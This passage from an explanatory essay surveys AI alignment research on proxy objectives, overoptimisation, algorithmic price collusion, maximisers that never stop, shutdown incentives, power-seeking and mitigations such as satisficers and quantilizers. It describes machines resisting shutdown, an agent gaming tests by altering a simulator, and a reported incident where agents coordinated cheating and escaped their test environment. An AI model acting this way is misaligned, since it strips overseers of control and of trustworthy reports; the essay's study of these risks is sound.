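Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that a person check the state of the world at regular intervals, then give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. These checks alone guarantee nothing, because in the worst case the robot could wreck an uncounted attribute for a tiny gain before the first one. The safest plan would then be to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it takes from uncounted attributes only what it needs for the counted ones. They also assume that U and C are smooth and that returns don't increase.

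The person chooses what to count by comparing sensitivities:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is the extra value from a little more of it, divided by the resources that increase uses. By Theorem 3, if the proxy counts the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, any small enough efficient change that raises the proxy also raises the true value. The person can get a series of guaranteed improvements by choosing the proxy this way at every review.

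In the clinic, the two sensitivities are 1/a and 1/b, where a is the hours of measured work and b the hours of unmeasured work. When a is two and b is eight, the sensitivities are 0.5 and 0.125, so managers should count a. When a is nine and b is one, they are about 0.11 and 1, so managers should count b instead. Either way, the clinic moves towards five hours of each, where the sensitivities are equal and the guarantee no longer holds.

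The robot must also make only small changes between reviews. If the scheduling program shifts half an hour between reviews, it can overshoot the best split by at most half an hour, which lowers the value by about 0.01. If it shifts four hours, it can go from the best split to nine hours and one before anybody checks, which lowers the value by 1.02. A fast machine therefore needs more frequent reviews than a slow one doing the same job.

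Cursor's engineers did something similar when they changed Composer's reward, but only because their monitoring had revealed the fault. The theorem assumes that people can tell which attributes they are neglecting, although they probably wrote an incomplete proxy because they couldn't. It also assumes that the robot doesn't interfere with the reviews. Still, the remedy matters for the dispute about endless learning, because it involves learning that never stops. In this model, the danger comes from pursuing a fixed measure for ever, and a system that kept learning what people want could be safer than one that didn't.

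### How much a safe objective has to contain

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* describes how bad an incomplete proxy can be, but not how complete a proxy must be to be safe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study this for objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent achieves them. In one of their examples, an agent maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A very capable agent could loosen the thresholds to reduce the number of outages and alter the simulator so that the software still passed, leaving the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent couldn't do this, and random changes to the code would probably never get past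 review.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe objective must contain about what people want:

information ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable outcome if it tried, averaged over the worlds it might be in. D measures the gap between an acceptable result and what people would get from an agent that pursued an arbitrary objective. If results lie between 0 and 1, the acceptable level is 0.5, and the arbitrary objective yields 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes.

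That is a manageable amount. Marklund and colleagues are much more pessimistic because they expect far larger numbers. An outcome for the grid agent is the whole future record of its code, data and tests, which might take terabytes to specify. A safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes in case some are unattainable. They also assume that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about other blackouts. In a second theorem, they assume an agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. People's values are surely more regular than this, so the true requirement may be lower.

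The theorem also applies only when there is a large gap between doing nothing useful and pursuing an arbitrary objective. The gap is enormous for a machine that runs a grid, but there is hardly any for a Go program, which would only play strange moves if it pursued an arbitrary objective. Marklund and colleagues' result is therefore another reason to care more about a machine's reach than about the breadth of its skills.

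They also give a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under mild conditions, even very little information about people's wishes is enough for a useful proxy, as long as the agent optimises that proxy only to a limited degree. The theorem proves that a good amount of optimisation exists but doesn't show how to find it. They leave open when frozen systems are safe, because a system that has stopped learning might still behave as if it were pursuing an outcome.

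### Measuring overoptimisation

Researchers have tried to find this amount by experiment. In a well-known early study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used language models and reward models, which are networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so they used one large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons to serve as proxies.

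The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The more answers there are to choose from, the further the selected answers move from what the model would normally write. Gao and colleagues called this distance d (the square root of a standard measure, the KL divergence) and found that the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score rises until d = α/2β and then falls. At twice that distance the gain is gone, and beyond it the answers are worse than if nobody had optimised them. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with R(d) = d(α − β log d).

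Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the decline. A larger language model started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same distance. That is mildly reassuring for people who expect a stronger optimiser to overshoot sooner, although the study tried only two sizes. A penalty for moving away from the original model helped no more than stopping early. Gao and colleagues also calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, training a new proxy k times along the way adds βd log k to the final score. Going from one proxy to ten therefore helps as much as going from ten to a hundred.

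Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since measured how far a given amount of feedback can take a model. They used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and let the proxies choose among up to 8,192 answers. Their theory predicts that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

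√ min(log M, K)

where K is the amount of optimisation, measured by the same KL divergence. The experiments fitted the predicted dependence on M closely, and it held when they made a third of the comparisons wrong. (For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well.)

The formula implies that K should grow only as fast as log M. More optimisation than that brings no further benefit and may do harm, while less wastes some of the feedback. The value of extra feedback also diminishes quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M by only about 40 per cent. A machine that optimised the same feedback for ever would soon pass the useful limit. One that kept collecting feedback could go further, though only slowly, if the formula also holds for feedback that arrives during use. Aouad and colleagues leave that case, and tests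 with real human judgements, to future work.

### Stopping early

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for the same pattern outside language models, in small artificial worlds including grids, cliffs and branching trees. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They generated pairs of true and proxy rewards that varied in similarity, then optimised the proxy harder and harder. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. The fall was less severe in agents that gave less weight to later rewards.

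Their explanation is geometric. They represent each policy by a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The possible lists form a solid with flat faces in many dimensions. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. Training on a proxy first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction. If this is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, the true reward rises too. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it slides along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

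This suggests when to stop. Suppose the engineers know that the true direction is within an angle θ of the proxy. A step at an angle φ from the proxy is certain to raise the true reward only if φ + θ is less than 90 degrees, which is the same as

cos φ > sin θ

If θ is 30 degrees, for example, training should stop once a step raises the proxy less than half as fast as the steepest possible step would. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this rule prevents overoptimisation, and it did so in all their experiments.

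However, stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because the rule has to protect every possible true reward within the angle θ. The rule also depends on knowing θ, and if the proxy is worse than the engineers think, the protection can fail completely. The protection might justify the lost reward in a medical device, but a company that ranks videos would probably not accept so large a loss.

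Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, doubt that developers of general-purpose AI could ever know enough to choose the stopping point. Training never fully meets its objective, because networks, data and computing time are finite, and the objective is itself only a proxy for what developers want. The effect of heavy optimisation depends on how the remaining errors are distributed. The highest-scoring candidates are still mostly good if very large errors are rarer than very large true values. If very large errors are more common, the highest scores come mostly from error, and the true value may stop improving or even fall without limit. Developers can't measure the errors without a formula for what they want, so Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should limit optimisation in advance and leave a safety margin.

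The advice is reasonable, but part of the argument is hasty. Maier and colleagues rely on mathematical results that cover particular families of distributions, and not knowing which kind of error a system has isn't evidence that it has the worst kind. The argument is also weaker for many narrow tasks, because their developers can test for the result they want, while a company that wants its users to be well informed can't. Someone who trains a system to find tumours can check a sample of its answers against biopsies and stop training when the real error rate starts to rise.

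### How pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high

Pricing software, which only sets prices to maximise profit, shows what simple, narrow learners can do in a real market. Researchers began to discuss "algorithmic collusion" around 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026). The term refers to cases where independent pricing algorithms learn to keep prices above the competitive level.

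The standard demonstration is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They put Q-learning algorithms in charge of competing firms in a simulated market. As in the grid-world experiment, each algorithm keeps running estimates, here of the long-run profit Q(s, p) from charging price p after a recent history of prices s. After each round it updates the estimate it has just used:

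Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [profit + γ max Q(s′, p′)]

Here α is a step size, s′ is the new history, and the maximum covers all the prices p′ the algorithm could charge next. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of future profit. The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, though less often over time.

The algorithms consistently learned to charge high prices, even though they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. If one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Suppose two shops each earn 10 a day at the high price. A shop that undercuts its rival earns 16 on the first day, but then only 5 a day for three days while the rival charges a low price too. Over the four days it earns 31, instead of the 40 it would have earned by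 keeping its price high. The finding held when Calvano and colleagues varied the firms' costs, demand, uncertainty and the number of firms.

A shop differs from the clinic because profit may be exactly what its owner wants, so from the owner's point of view nothing has gone wrong. The measure is incomplete only from the point of view of the customers, whose money it doesn't count. Aligning the machine more closely with its owner would not help them.

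The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for sudden changes in the way each station set its prices. Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To allow for this, they used decisions at brand headquarters to predict adoption by individual stations. In the 2020 working paper, Assad reports that adoption raised margins by 9 per cent, but only where a station had local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted, and rose by 28 per cent if both did. (A margin is the difference between price and cost. If a station makes 8 cents a litre, 28 per cent is just over 2 cents.)

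The pattern is consistent with the software weakening competition, since a station with no rivals had no competition to weaken. But the study infers adoption from prices and doesn't observe the algorithms at work, so it can't show that they learned to punish price cuts. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, suggest in a 2023 article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that stations may instead coordinate through a shared software supplier. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that the German evidence suggests collusion takes a couple of years to develop, similar to collusion between people. In the paper's simulations, more advanced algorithms sometimes learned to collude much faster than Q-learning did.

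Other research casts doubt on how robust learned collusion is. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) describes experiments in which prices became competitive again when algorithms met opponents they hadn't trained with, or when the algorithms' own exploration favoured low prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which studies pricing by language models, notes that most of the research covers markets with two firms, and that theory and laboratory experiments with people suggest collusion is harder with more firms.

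The punishment explanation is also in doubt. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the original experiment and got the same high prices and apparent retaliation. They then switched learning off and tested the frozen policies. The retaliation deterred only price cuts that no profit-maximising firm would choose. Better-chosen cuts would have been profitable, but the algorithms never tried them. If this is right, prices stayed high because learning had stalled, not because retaliation made every price cut unprofitable. Freezing such a system would not lower prices, because it would keep charging the high price it was stuck on.

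Even simpler software can have the same effect. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies programs that estimate demand from past sales and then charge the price that looks most profitable. If their model of demand is wrong, they can arrive at high prices without threats or punishment. Such results weaken the comparison with a human cartel, but customers still pay too much.

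*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a comparison in which algorithms reached competitive prices when they were given what every possible price would have earned, but ended up with high prices when they were given only the result of the price they had charged. In that case, better information helped customers without limiting how hard the algorithms optimised for profit. The paper also notes that an audit can miss collusion if the auditor doesn't know the sellers' costs, because a collusive price may look like the competitive price of a firm with higher costs.

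## Why finishing a task may not end the effort

The clinic's scheduling program could always increase its measured work a little, and a shop can nearly always want more profit, but many other jobs have an end. A machine told to make a million paperclips seems to be finished after the millionth, and Drexler's case for trusting bounded services depends on jobs that end this way. But three well-known thought experiments suggest that the machine might carry on anyway if it is a maximiser, meaning it picks the action that scores highest on its objective.

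### Paperclips, a cauldron and a proof

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a machine told to make a fixed number of paperclips might not stop when it reaches that number. A limit is meant to prevent the machine from turning everything within reach into paperclips and factories, as it might if told to make as many as possible. John Danaher, in an essay on the book's argument for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, suggests a target of between 800,000 and 1.5 million. Bostrom argues that the machine could never be completely certain it had succeeded, since its evidence comes from senses that might be wrong. It would keep making paperclips to reduce the chance that it had fallen short, and it might build an enormous computer to look for obscure ways it could have failed. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter,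 makes the same point about a machine that only has to make ten paperclips.

*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) uses an example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares imagines that the broom runs a program that scores a full cauldron above an empty one, searches through the available actions and takes one with a high expected score. Overfilling the cauldron adds nothing to the score, but the broom keeps fetching water because the cauldron might leak, or because "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

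Soares offers the broom as a replacement for pictures of the Terminator. The broom causes a flood by following its instructions exactly, and it doesn't need to experience anything or even have a model of itself to do so. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to worry that intelligent machines will develop human desires or rebel against their instructions.

The mathematical case concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which has important consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. A machine told to prove it takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers for more computing power. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* attributes the idea to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an Alignment Forum entry, says more cautiously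 that it "possibly originates" with him. Minsky (1984) did express the general worry in his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, where he wrote that the ultimate risk would come from goal-achieving programs that use learning to make themselves increasingly powerful. He warned that a slight accident of careless design could then lead such a machine to put its goals ahead of ours.

Minsky's machine expands because it hasn't been able to finish its job, while the paperclip machine and the broom carry on after they have probably succeeded.

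### The last fraction of a per cent

All three machines act on the same calculation. Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores 0, so the expected score is the probability of success. A broom that is 99.9 per cent sure the cauldron is full has an expected score of 0.999 if it stops. If another bucket would make it 99.99 per cent sure, carrying on raises the expected score to 0.9999. The gain is only 0.0009, but a maximiser takes the higher number however small the difference. Reaching 99.999 per cent would then add another 0.00009, and so on. The possible gains total at most 0.001, but there is always another to be had as long as some doubt remains.

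Soares distinguishes a goal that looks limited from one that is. The broom's score has a maximum, but the broom maximises the *expected* score, so its work never ends.

The calculation relies on several assumptions. The machine must be a maximiser, which few machines are. A pump that switches off when a float rises will stop even if the float is faulty, because it doesn't calculate the probability of a fault. The machine must also have something useful left to do, and be able to find it. A chess engine in a winning position can do nothing except play good moves, even if unplugging its opponent might help it. Finally, the extra effort must not lower the machine's score.

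The extra effort also must not backfire. If the broom is 99.9 per cent sure of success and seizing the village well gives angry villagers a 1 per cent chance of emptying the cauldron, seizing the well lowers its expected score. This makes quiet precautions, such as counting the paperclips again, much more likely than conquest. Bostrom's argument avoids this problem by assuming a superintelligence with a decisive advantage over everybody else. Danaher thinks that such a machine might or might not make outlandish possibilities probable, and says he doesn't know what to make of them, which seems a fair verdict on the more extreme versions of the argument. The calculation shows only what a maximiser would do if it had opportunities without drawbacks or risks, and it may not have any.

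Someone could also switch the machine off. Soares answers that a machine clever enough to see that shutdown would lower its score has a reason to prevent it. Here the machine does need a small self-model, in which it is something that people can turn off. Engineers might change the objective so that the machine scores points for being suspended once somebody presses a button. It would then have a reason to get the button pressed if being suspended was easier than filling the cauldron, and a reason to prevent this if filling the cauldron was easier. They might instead balance the scores so that the machine expects the same score whether or not the button is pressed. It would then leave the button alone, but it would plan as if nobody would ever press it, and would approve an update that deleted the button's code.

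*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) offers a partial solution. If a machine is uncertain what a person wants, the person's decision to switch it off is useful evidence that it was about to do something bad, so the machine has a reason to allow it. Endless learning could weaken this protection, because the machine has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident about what people want. Soares suggests another option, restricting the machine's thinking to permitted domains that don't include its own shutdown. This is one of the better arguments for narrow competence, since a Go program has no way to represent a switch and so can't resist being switched off.

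### How long the machine looks ahead

The broom's task should end. An endless task gives a machine a further reason for drastic action, because a permanent improvement keeps adding to the total. Suppose a factory machine can give up 5 units of output now to secure its own power supply, and would then make 1 extra unit at every later step. If only three steps remain, it gains at most 3 units for the 5 it gave up, so its total output falls. If later units count as much as present ones, the plan raises total output only when at least six later steps remain.

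If the task has no end, the answer depends on the discount factor γ, by which the machine multiplies a result for each step it lies in the future. The extra output is worth

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

This is more than 5 when γ > 5(1 − γ), which means when γ is greater than 5/6.

| Discount factor | Present value of 1 unit at every later step | Is it worth giving up 5 units? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | No |
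| 0.8 | 4 | No |
| 5/6 | 5 | It makes no difference |
| 0.9 | 9 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 99 | Yes |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the machine would give up almost 99 units for the same benefit. Some methods for endless tasks don't discount, and instead maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited run. A one-off loss doesn't change that average, however large it is, so the machine would give up five million units to gain a thousandth of a unit at every later step.

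"Forever" can be misleading, because how long a machine runs is different from how far ahead it looks. A news feed that maximises the chance of the next click could run for fifty years with a horizon of one step. The length of each step also matters. If a machine with a discount factor of 0.99 makes a decision every second, a result ten minutes away counts for only about 0.24 per cent of its full value. If it makes one every month, a result ten years away still counts for about 30 per cent. An owner who wants to know whether a machine has a reason to make long-term investments in its own position should therefore ask about its horizon in days or years, not its retirement date.

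In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) respond to this kind of concern by recommending that governments stop developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. These are systems that prefer one plan to another when they expect it to serve a given goal better over a long period. They argue that such an agent would have an incentive to escape human control, and that testing it would be either dangerous or uninformative, because it might behave well just to pass. The proposal is more precise than a ban on general AI, since it would still allow a very knowledgeable translation system that plans no further than the document it is translating. But it would be difficult to enforce if training can produce long-term planning that nobody designed.

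### Is power useful for almost any goal?

The factory machine secured its power supply because this helped it make things, but a reliable supply would help with many other jobs too. Instrumental convergence is the idea that machines with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping their goals unchanged. Soares borrows an example from Russell in which a robot sent to fetch milk takes the safer road, not out of any fear of death, but because it can't bring back any milk if a lorry destroys it.

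In *The Basic AI Drives*, an influential early case for this, Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special precautions. Real chess engines have never done anything like this, even without such precautions, because they deal only with positions on a board. Omohundro's robot has a narrow goal but is competent enough to break into computers, so it is more like the paperclip machine than a real chess engine.

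Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalised part of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Suppose, for example, that a machine must end up permanently in one of four states. It reaches one by letting people switch it off, and can reach the other three only by staying on. If we choose its goal at random, without favouring any state, there is a 3/4 chance that the goal gives it a reason to stay on, although none of the possible goals includes survival. The paper generalises this to many worlds with a similar symmetry. When the discount factor is close to 1, the best policies for most goals keep more final outcomes available.

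The theorem is about perfect policies in small, fully known worlds, and "power" in it means having more options. A robot that keeps its battery charged is seeking power in this sense. David Thorstad (2024) argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that there are serious problems with using this theorem and others like it to support the fear that AI will disempower humanity. He seems right that the mathematics alone doesn't justify that fear. Charging a battery and overthrowing a government both keep options open, but overthrowing a government takes far more effort and is far less likely to succeed.

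J. Dmitri Gallow tested the idea with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He also supposed that a machine's desires were random, and asked which choices a rational machine would then favour. He found a tendency towards choices that leave less to chance, offer more choices later, or preserve the machine's desires. He didn't find a general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument supports Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

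In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But the claim may not help us predict much, because we often can't say which of two options gives a machine more power until we know its goal. A billion dollars and a laboratory full of viruses both give power, but for different purposes. The claim is more useful for predicting what an agent will do if it has a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would help with almost any goal.

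These objections are strong against an argument from random goals. They are less reassuring about a machine built to maximise one output for ever, because nobody chooses its goal at random. If the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, metal, electricity and running time are useful by definition, so no theorem about typical goals is needed. Whether the machine can get these resources without people's consent depends on its competence and reach.

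### The Riemann hypothesis in 2026

Minsky's example now has a real counterpart. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints.

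In August, Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none of them worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. Sumner mostly just sent messages such as "keep going". Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the relevant zeros lie where Riemann said they would, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2 per cent.

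In October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) describes as a stepping stone to the full hypothesis. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says of the final proof that he had the idea of combining two quite different techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and guided the work to the right version of the real problem. Claude then went far ahead of him. Among many other steps, it proposed how long a certain chain of constructions had to be, which he expected to astonish other mathematicians. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he made the discovery late on 15 November, and their work produced more than 250,000 pages.

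The proof didn't require a planet's worth of computers. Minsky's machine expands because it estimates that the available computing power is inadequate, but one company's resources were enough for this problem. The argument loses its most famous example but still applies, since somebody could give a machine a harder problem, or one with no solution.

The proof is less informative about what a maximiser would do, because Claude wasn't working as one. A person chose the problem and steered the work. If anything, Claude showed too little persistence in August and needed encouragement to continue after its first ideas failed. But that was one model in one project, and other agents have reacted to failure very differently. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated a 2026 incident in which OpenAI had accidentally given a large group of agents security tasks that they couldn't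 complete legitimately. More than 1,200 agents set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate cheating, and hundreds broke out of their test environment. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said they also worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful. This behaviour is much closer to Minsky's worry, even though the tasks lasted only days.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* connects the proof to Bostrom's version of the scenario, in which the machine converts the solar system into computing material, and offers two interpretations. The proof could mean that dangerous superintelligence is close, or it could reflect an ability that doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, favours the first. He expects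 the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", which includes improving AI. Under either interpretation, the proof is evidence of competence, but it doesn't indicate whether such a capable machine would stop when it had finished.

We can learn more about stopping from how the proof was checked. Dozens of people compiled the code, and the communities ran several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. As Understanding AI points out, the result could be wrong only if all these programs had unnoticed bugs. A maximiser rewarded for a correct proof would treat even this tiny possibility as a reason to keep checking. The mathematicians stopped after a day because they had other uses for their time and computers.

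### Deadlines and effort costs

People stop because continuing uses up effort and resources, and because a result is often useful only if it arrives in time. Engineers could build either consideration into a machine's objective.

Gallow describes a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or make itself more intelligent first, because that would delay the milk. But after delivering the milk, a maximiser could still spend the rest of time confirming that it had done so. A deadline works better, because if the goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing the machine does in the eleventh minute can affect whether it succeeded.

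A deadline removes a machine's incentive to take control of the future, but the machine might still be uncertain whether its clock is right. Engineers can deal with this by making the program stop after ten minutes, whatever its estimate of the time. A more practical problem is that a deadline gives the machine an incentive to neglect what happens afterwards. A robot arm judged only on its output by Friday might wear out its joints to meet the target, and a delivery machine might drive dangerously.

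An owner can often set deadlines for a job that never ends by dividing it up. A factory owner could ask for a million paperclips each day and score each day separately, so that seizing a mine today wouldn't raise today's score unless the metal arrived before midnight. This works only if the learning process keeps the days separate too. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners designed to pursue only their immediate reward. When an outer process repeatedly copied the learners that had performed best over time, it could favour ones that gave up reward now to get more later. Similarly, a company that retrains a news feed for the next click, but keeps whichever version has the best annual revenue, could favour versions that give up clicks now for more revenue later.

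An effort cost lowers the score for each action. If each round of checking lowers the broom's score by 0.0001, going from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent is still worthwhile because it gains 0.0009. The next round would gain only 0.00009, so the broom stops. This answers the thought experiment well and resembles Drexler's suggestion of rewarding a translation system for using little computing time.

However, the cost has to include all the effort that matters. If it counts only the machine's own electricity, the machine can reduce it by running its calculations on somebody else's computers. This is the incomplete-proxy problem again, except that the measure omits costs instead of benefits. Effort costs also deter the machine less as the horizon gets longer. The 5 units in the factory example were such a cost, and with an endless task they deterred the machine only while its discount factor was below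 5/6.

### Target ranges and satisficers

A target range gives full marks for any result between two limits. If a machine scores 1 for making between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips and 0 otherwise, it has no reason to make two million. It still has a reason to recount, since it can't be certain that the total is in the range. A range therefore limits how much the machine produces but not how much trouble it takes to be sure. (Whether today's language models keep to a range when somebody gives them one is a separate question, which only experiments can answer.)

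A satisficer allows for this doubt by accepting any action whose expected score is above a set threshold, no matter how far above. With a threshold of 95 per cent, a broom that puts its chance of success at 99.9 per cent can stop.

In Danaher's account, Bostrom objects that nothing guarantees the machine will reach a 95 per cent chance of success in a way people would find sensible. Suppose filling the cauldron normally has a 96 per cent chance of success, and taking over the village water supply has a 99.99 per cent chance. A satisficer with a threshold of 95 per cent would accept either plan, with no preference for the modest one. Its choice depends on the order in which it considers them.

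In a 2011 post called *Satisficers Want to Become Maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong argued that one acceptable plan will often be for the satisficer to turn itself into a maximiser, since a maximiser would very probably exceed the threshold. Nothing in the satisficer's goal rules this out, and rewriting itself might be easier than working out a detailed plan. The title is a little too strong, because a satisficer has no preference among plans above the threshold. A satisficer that can't modify itself or build other machines can't follow such a plan, and one that considers ordinary plans first will probably choose one of those.

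An endless task causes a different problem, because a modest threshold can become an extreme demand. Suppose the broom must have a 95 per cent chance of finding the cauldron full at every one of N checks, and each check has an independent chance p of failure. It then needs

(1 − p)ᴺ ≥ 0.95

For a single check, p can be as high as 5 per cent. For a million checks, it can be at most about 5 in 100 million, and for an endless series it must approach zero. A satisficer with this goal would have nearly as much reason as a maximiser to secure the water supply and guard the cauldron. The owner should set the threshold for each day's result, not for the whole future.

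### Penalties for side effects

Instead of limiting how hard a machine tries, engineers can penalise the changes it makes that the task didn't call for. The simplest form is

score = R − λD

where R is the reward for the task, D measures how much the machine has disturbed the world, and λ sets how much disturbance counts. If λ is too small, the penalty has little effect. If it is too large, the machine does nothing.

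Choosing what to compare the world with is surprisingly hard. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explores this problem. If D compares the world with how it was at the start, a robot near a sushi conveyor belt has a reason to stop a person from eating the sushi, because eating it changes the world. If D compares the world with how it would have been had the robot done nothing, the robot may undo its own good work. In the paper's example, a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back on the belt to break, because it would have broken if the robot had done nothing. A medical machine with this fault might cure a patient and then try to cancel the effects of the cure.

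They avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing *at that moment*. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the robot has no reason to put it back. If a machine never stops, however, its past changes become part of the baseline for judging later ones. A thousand actions could each count as a small disturbance and together transform a workplace.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) chose a different measure of disturbance in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. They gave the machine a set of other goals, which it doesn't pursue, and penalised any change in how well it *could* pursue them:

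D = average over goals i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the machine could do on goal i after taking action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Breaking a machine tool counts as a disturbance because it makes some goals harder. Taking control of a power station also counts, because it makes many goals easier. The penalty therefore applies to acquiring the means that instrumental convergence predicts a machine will seek, even when doing so breaks nothing.

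This worked well in small grid worlds, and it is probably the most direct answer to Omohundro. But it doesn't distinguish harmful changes from useful ones, and some jobs require large changes. A surgeon who restores someone's sight, for example, greatly changes what that person can do. Because the penalty measures the machine's own abilities, it could also miss serious harm to people that leaves those abilities unchanged.

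### Sampling from ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor (2016) proposed a limit with a mathematical guarantee in *Quantilizers*. A quantilizer starts with a list of ordinary actions, such as everything a competent person might do in the job, and a probability for each. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top-scoring ones whose probabilities add up to a fraction q, and picks one of them at random. If q is 0.01, it chooses from the best 1% of what that person might do. Taking over the water supply is so rare among ordinary ways to fill a cauldron that the machine will probably not choose it, even if it would score highest.

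The guarantee is easy to derive. Let P(a) be the ordinary probability of action a, and h(a) the harm it does, which is never less than zero. Keeping only a fraction q of the probability multiplies the chance of each remaining action by at most 1/q, so

expected harm = Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ Σ P(a) h(a) / q = (ordinary expected harm) / q

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing a. If the ordinary expected harm is 0.0001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.01. Nobody has to list the possible harms or measure them, which is a great advantage over a penalty. The engineers need only a reason to believe that ordinary behaviour is safe enough.

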